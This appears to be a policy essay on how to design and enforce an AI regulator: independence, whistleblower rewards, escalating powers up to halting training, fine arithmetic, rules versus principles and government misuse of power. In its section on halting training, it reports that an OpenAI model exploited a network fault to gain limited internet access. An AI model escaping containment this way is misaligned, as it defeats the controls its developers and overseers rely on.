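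A fixed term that ministers can end early only for misconduct or incapacity makes it safer for a regulator's leader to take unpopular decisions, though it also protects a leader who is too lenient. In January 2025 British ministers who wanted more emphasis on growth pushed out the chair of the competition authority more than two years before his term was due to end. His temporary replacement had once run Amazon's British business. The economists Nicolò Fraccaroli, Rhiannon Sowerbutts and Andrew Whitworth studied reforms in 43 countries and found that banks had fewer bad loans where their regulators became more independent. This is only moderate evidence, because governments that make regulators more independent may also be improving their banks in other ways.

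Before Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, the agencies that inspected oil platforms also had an interest in producing oil. Britain moved its inspectors to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991, then gave them more staff and a new law soon afterwards, so nobody can isolate the effect of the move. Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the agency still certified the Boeing 737 MAX two decades later. A separate safety mandate therefore seems worth having but weak on its own.

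*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce. The location is convenient because the department already houses the government's model testers, but the board would not be independent of a department whose main job is to help American business.

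### Reasons, careers and whistleblowers

British officials kept the 2001 cladding test confidential, so nobody outside the department could ask why the guidance stayed the same. A law could require an AI regulator to publish its reasons if it receives a serious warning and takes no action within, say, 60 days. Similarly, the US transportation secretary must answer each recommendation from the national accident investigators within 90 days and explain any refusal. The investigators count about four in five of their recommendations as adopted, though many of those would probably have been adopted without this requirement.

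A written answer also does not guarantee action. After the Lakanal House fire, the department replied to the coroner within the required 56 days and promised new guidance, but it had still not finished that guidance when Grenfell burned. The regulator's reasons should therefore include a date for any promised action, and a legislative committee should check what was done by then. The committee could hear the reasons in private if publishing them would help someone misuse a model.

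Research on officials who leave for the industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who went on to defend companies had, on average, been tougher while at the SEC, perhaps to show off their skill. A ban on moving to a supervised company makes more sense for officials who decide that company's cases than for junior engineers who design tests.

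Limits on careers also have to cover a regulator's leaders. A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the chair of another parliamentary committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. She did not accuse him of misusing information, and ARIA is not a regulator. But an AI regulator would face the same question about its board members, and it is easier to settle before one of them takes a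 job at an AI company.

Rotating supervisors addresses the complaint from the New York Fed that staff grew too close to their banks within weeks. The best evidence on rotation comes from American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn, on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded these banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Since both groups inspected the same banks, much of the difference came from the examiners. Wills suggests moving supervisors at least every five years. However, rapid turnover did not help at Northern Rock, so a regulator should replace a team one or two people at a time.

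Employees often know about a danger long before the regulator does. Boeing's representatives knew about the slow reactions in the simulator, and Pike River's miners reported the methane. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where an employee who exposes a fraud against the government can receive part of the money the government recovers. Most employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or suffered at work.

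Staff at AI developers have more to lose by speaking out than most employees, because much of their pay is in shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) reports that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns. California protects whistleblowers at developers, but mainly those whose jobs involve managing safety risks. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers, as 高 reported, and a complaint tool for the public. None of these offers whistleblowers a reward. A reward of a tenth of a $600 million fine would be $60 million, enough to cover the shares most employees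 would be risking.

### From a question to a halt

In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and take increasingly severe steps if a company does not cooperate. It will seldom need the severe steps, but companies respond better to persuasion when they know what could follow. For years ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, had few options between negotiating with a big bank and taking away its licence.

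An AI regulator would start with written questions. If the answers revealed a weakness, it would order the developer to fix it by a set date. If the developer missed the date, the regulator could limit how people use the model, for example by stopping the developer from taking new customers or switching off the model's ability to act online. As a last step, the regulator could halt the model's release or further training.

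| Step | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Yes | Prosecutors can, when investigating | No general power |
| Order a fix | Yes, but the law sets no deadline | No | No |
| Limit a model's use | Yes, by restricting its sale | No | No |
| Halt or reverse a release | Yes | No | No |
| Halt training | No express power | No | No |

The EU has most of these steps. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online guide to the law, AI Act Service Desk, requires a request for information to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. *Article 92* lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and appoint independent experts to examine the model. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an examination has raised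 "serious and substantiated concern".

Before any of this, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This should be quicker than a court case, but the article sets no time limit on the dialogue, and SVB's supervisors showed how long such talks can last.

Article 93 does not mention training, although a model can acquire dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company hears of it. Halting training is practical. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, described how an OpenAI model exploited a network fault in September to get limited access to the internet, and how the company, on its own initiative, paused some training while it improved its defences. Pausing training leaves expensive computers idle but cuts off no customers,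 so a regulator could justify it more easily than withdrawing a model that millions of people use. A halt could expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it, which would let the regulator act quickly without giving it the final decision.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposed a way to enforce a halt to the use of released models. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them. Business customers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. If the government suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model, even if its developer was abroad. Hadfield left open whether the check should also apply to a company that downloads a model and runs it privately, where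 it would be much harder to enforce. The check would not cover a model that only its developer uses.

### The price of skipping a safety measure

Suppose a developer considers skipping a safety measure that costs $50 million. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, skipping the measure saves $49 million even when punishment is certain. California's $1 million cap applies to each violation, so a court would have to find 50 violations to cancel the saving.

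The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for this company. Skipping the measure stops paying once the chance of that fine reaches

$50 million ÷ $600 million = 0.083

or about one in 12. The answer depends heavily on the size of the company.

| Worldwide turnover | Fine of 3% | Chance of punishment at which skipping stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million | Skipping always pays |
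| $5 billion | $150 million | 33% |
| $20 billion | $600 million | 8.3% |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 3.3% |

A one-in-12 chance of punishment is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the regulator has to learn of the breach, recognise it and punish it. If the three steps are equally likely, each needs a chance of about 44%, since 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 is roughly 0.085. Mills reported that the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, which gives the office about one evaluator for each. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. If the company expects a fine of $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of punishment has to be 83%.

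The Schatz and Warner bill would instead allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation would have to last 200 days to cost a firm $50 million. If the chance of punishment were one in four, it would have to last 800 days for the expected penalty to reach that amount. A daily penalty therefore encourages firms to fix known problems quickly but only weakly deters violations that the regulator may never find.

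The power to halt a release could deter the company more than either kind of fine. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so stopping all its sales for one day would lose it more revenue than the safety measure costs. Few halts would cover everything a company sells, but the company could lose customers to a rival and keep losing revenue after the halt ends.

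### How principles harden into rules

A principle becomes more specific each time a regulator applies it and publishes the decision. Suppose a developer asks whether "adequate" security requires cutting its training computers off from the internet, and the regulator answers that it does. Other developers will probably follow, because anyone who does something else will have to defend it. Once most of them have cut the connection, the regulator can make this a rule without disrupting many developers. By Kaplow's reasoning, making a rule is most worthwhile for questions that come up often.

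A poorly chosen rule can become difficult to change in the same way, as Britain's guidance on cladding did. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and that threshold may already be going out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticised such laws in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when given more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

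The threshold is also less precise than it looks. Someone has to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing that another model used to produce training data. Two states could decide differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

Some requirements are nevertheless ready to become rules.

| Requirement | Ready to be a rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
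| Report a serious incident within a fixed time | Yes | New York has already chosen 72 hours |
| Keep test results and records of safety decisions for a fixed period | Yes | The duty does not depend on how models work |
| Give approved testers access before release | Yes | Developers already do this voluntarily |
| Keep training computers off the live internet | Nearly | OpenAI does this, but some research may need exceptions |
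| Bring out a model's full abilities when testing it | No | The best method differs between models |
| Keep risk acceptably low | No | Nobody has agreed on a limit or a way to measure it |

A rule can set a precise deadline for reporting incidents and still define an incident broadly. California's law had a deadline too, but its narrow definition left out the break-in at Hugging Face. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, also thought concrete rules on training security and incident reporting were practical. He was more doubtful about a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, because he could not tell whether it would cover a programmer who uses AI to speed up a training run.

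Acceptable risk is the hardest requirement to turn into a rule. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, described continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. More research would narrow that disagreement, but it can't settle how much danger people should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software.

The law could specify when the regulator must reconsider a requirement. The regulator might have to consider writing a rule once most developers have adopted the same practice, or once it has decided the same question five times. Agreement between two independent teams testing the same model would be another good reason to consider one. Any serious incident that a rule failed to cover should prompt a review of that rule. Each rule could also lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it, though renewals would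 take up staff time and give companies a regular chance to lobby.

### Other ways to regulate developers

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes leaving most of the technical work to private regulators. A government would set the outcomes and license several competing firms, and every developer would have to hire one. The government might require, for example, that a model not make biological weapons easier to build than existing tools do. Each private regulator would then design its own tests, apply them to its customers, and lose its licence if its methods did not achieve the outcome. Jack Clark was at OpenAI when the paper was written and later co-founded Anthropic.

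This could attract money and talent that governments struggle to find, because a private regulator could raise investment and pay competitive salaries. Hadfield compared it to FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. But FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC must approve its rules, so its record does not show whether competition would help.

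Hadfield expects private regulators to be no more prone to capture than a government agency, and perhaps less, because a lenient one risks losing its licence and all its customers. But the credit rating agencies also had a reputation to lose, and Clark and Hadfield discussed them and the 737 MAX as warnings about private checking. There are only about five frontier developers, so a private regulator that offended one might lose a fifth of the market, while losing its licence would be a more distant threat. A government could assign private regulators to developers at random, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat, but the regulators would then no longer compete for customers.

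The government would also have to judge whether the outcome had been achieved. Self-driving cars are a good place to try the idea because the government can count accidents involving them. For biological weapons, it would need to know whether a private regulator's tests were any good, which takes much of the expertise it was hoping to hire. Hadfield replies that checking a few private regulators should take less expertise than checking every developer. That is plausible where there are hundreds of developers, but less so where there are five.

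Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They compared AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the firm's controls fail. Drug companies, they argued, are different because their products stay the same after they leave the factory. Some dangers also don't come from a single model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or combine two models that are each harmless alone.

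They also warned against a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Coglianese and Lazer had described the same problem with planning.

Regulating the company fits well with supervision and would be familiar to a bank regulator. Its weakness is that it can miss a small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger developer's methods. A law could cover companies that spend above a threshold and let the regulator add others by name, as the European Commission can designate individual models.

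Liability would rely on courts to make developers pay for harm after it happens. It needs no new agency and compensates victims, who often have information that regulators lack. But a court has to work out whether the model or the business using it was at fault, and Lorica doubted that insurers could price risks with so little history. Developers can also use contracts to pass liability on to their customers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to do this, although their customers are often less able to prevent the harm. Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster of that size.

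The remaining alternative is to write detailed rules from the start. Rules are harder to negotiate away, and an agency that lacks experts or is reluctant to act can enforce them more easily. England's ban on combustible cladding is a good example, but AI models have no equivalent of a fire rating. Hadfield thinks AI is too complex and changes too quickly to specify in detail what developers should do. She is probably right about tests and safeguards, but that is no reason to delay the simpler rules in the table above.

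### When a government misuses its discretion

A regulator strong enough to halt a model could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that the danger is real. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

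Two courts reached different conclusions about the government's actions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, made under another law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two judges to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

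Opponents of a strong regulator can point out that officials used a broad power against a company that had disagreed with them, and that one court let them. Supporters can answer that another court found the parallel designation unconstitutional. They can add that the government acted without an AI regulator, using powers Congress had created for other purposes, so leaving AI developers unregulated would not have protected Anthropic.

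The case is still a good argument for drafting a regulator's powers narrowly. The law could allow the regulator to act only on listed safety grounds, forbid it to consider a company's political views or its refusal of a government contract, and require it to give written reasons that a judge could test quickly. Fixed terms would also help, because a leader whom ministers cannot easily dismiss is freer to refuse when they want a company punished. Judges tend to defer to governments on national security, so a safety regulator should not be able to avoid review just by citing national security.

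### If a developer withholds its models

A developer might also respond to a strict regulator by keeping its best models out of the country. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that light regulation does not guarantee access either. The US government blocked people outside America from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and Britain could do nothing about it. He added that a regulator would not have to ban models automatically, and that being able to choose whether to ban them would strengthen Britain's position in negotiations.

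Ritchie took seriously the objection that a virus designed with a foreign model would reach Britain even if the model was not on sale there, and that British scientists might then want the same model to find a cure. He thought this argument held only where defence is easier than attack. An attacker can keep trying until one virus works, but defenders need a working vaccine in time to stop it.

Developers could also become less willing to let the AI Security Institute test their models if they feared a regulator would use the results against them. Ritchie proposes keeping the two bodies separate and strictly limiting what they share. That would protect cooperation but could repeat a failure in the 737 MAX case, where people acting for the FAA knew of a dangerous test result but had no duty to pass it on. The institute should at least have to tell the regulator about a risk of mass casualties.

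The size of a country's market affects how much pressure it can apply. Suppose a developer earns $800 million of its $20 billion turnover in Britain. It would be unlikely to leave over a $26 million levy, but it might leave over a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million. A fine of 3% of British sales would be only $24 million, less than half the cost of the safety measure the company had skipped. The EU has less of this problem because its market is much larger. Smaller countries could gain some of the same leverage by accepting one another's test results and agreeing to restrict a dangerous model together, so that a developer could not escape the restriction by leaving just one of them.
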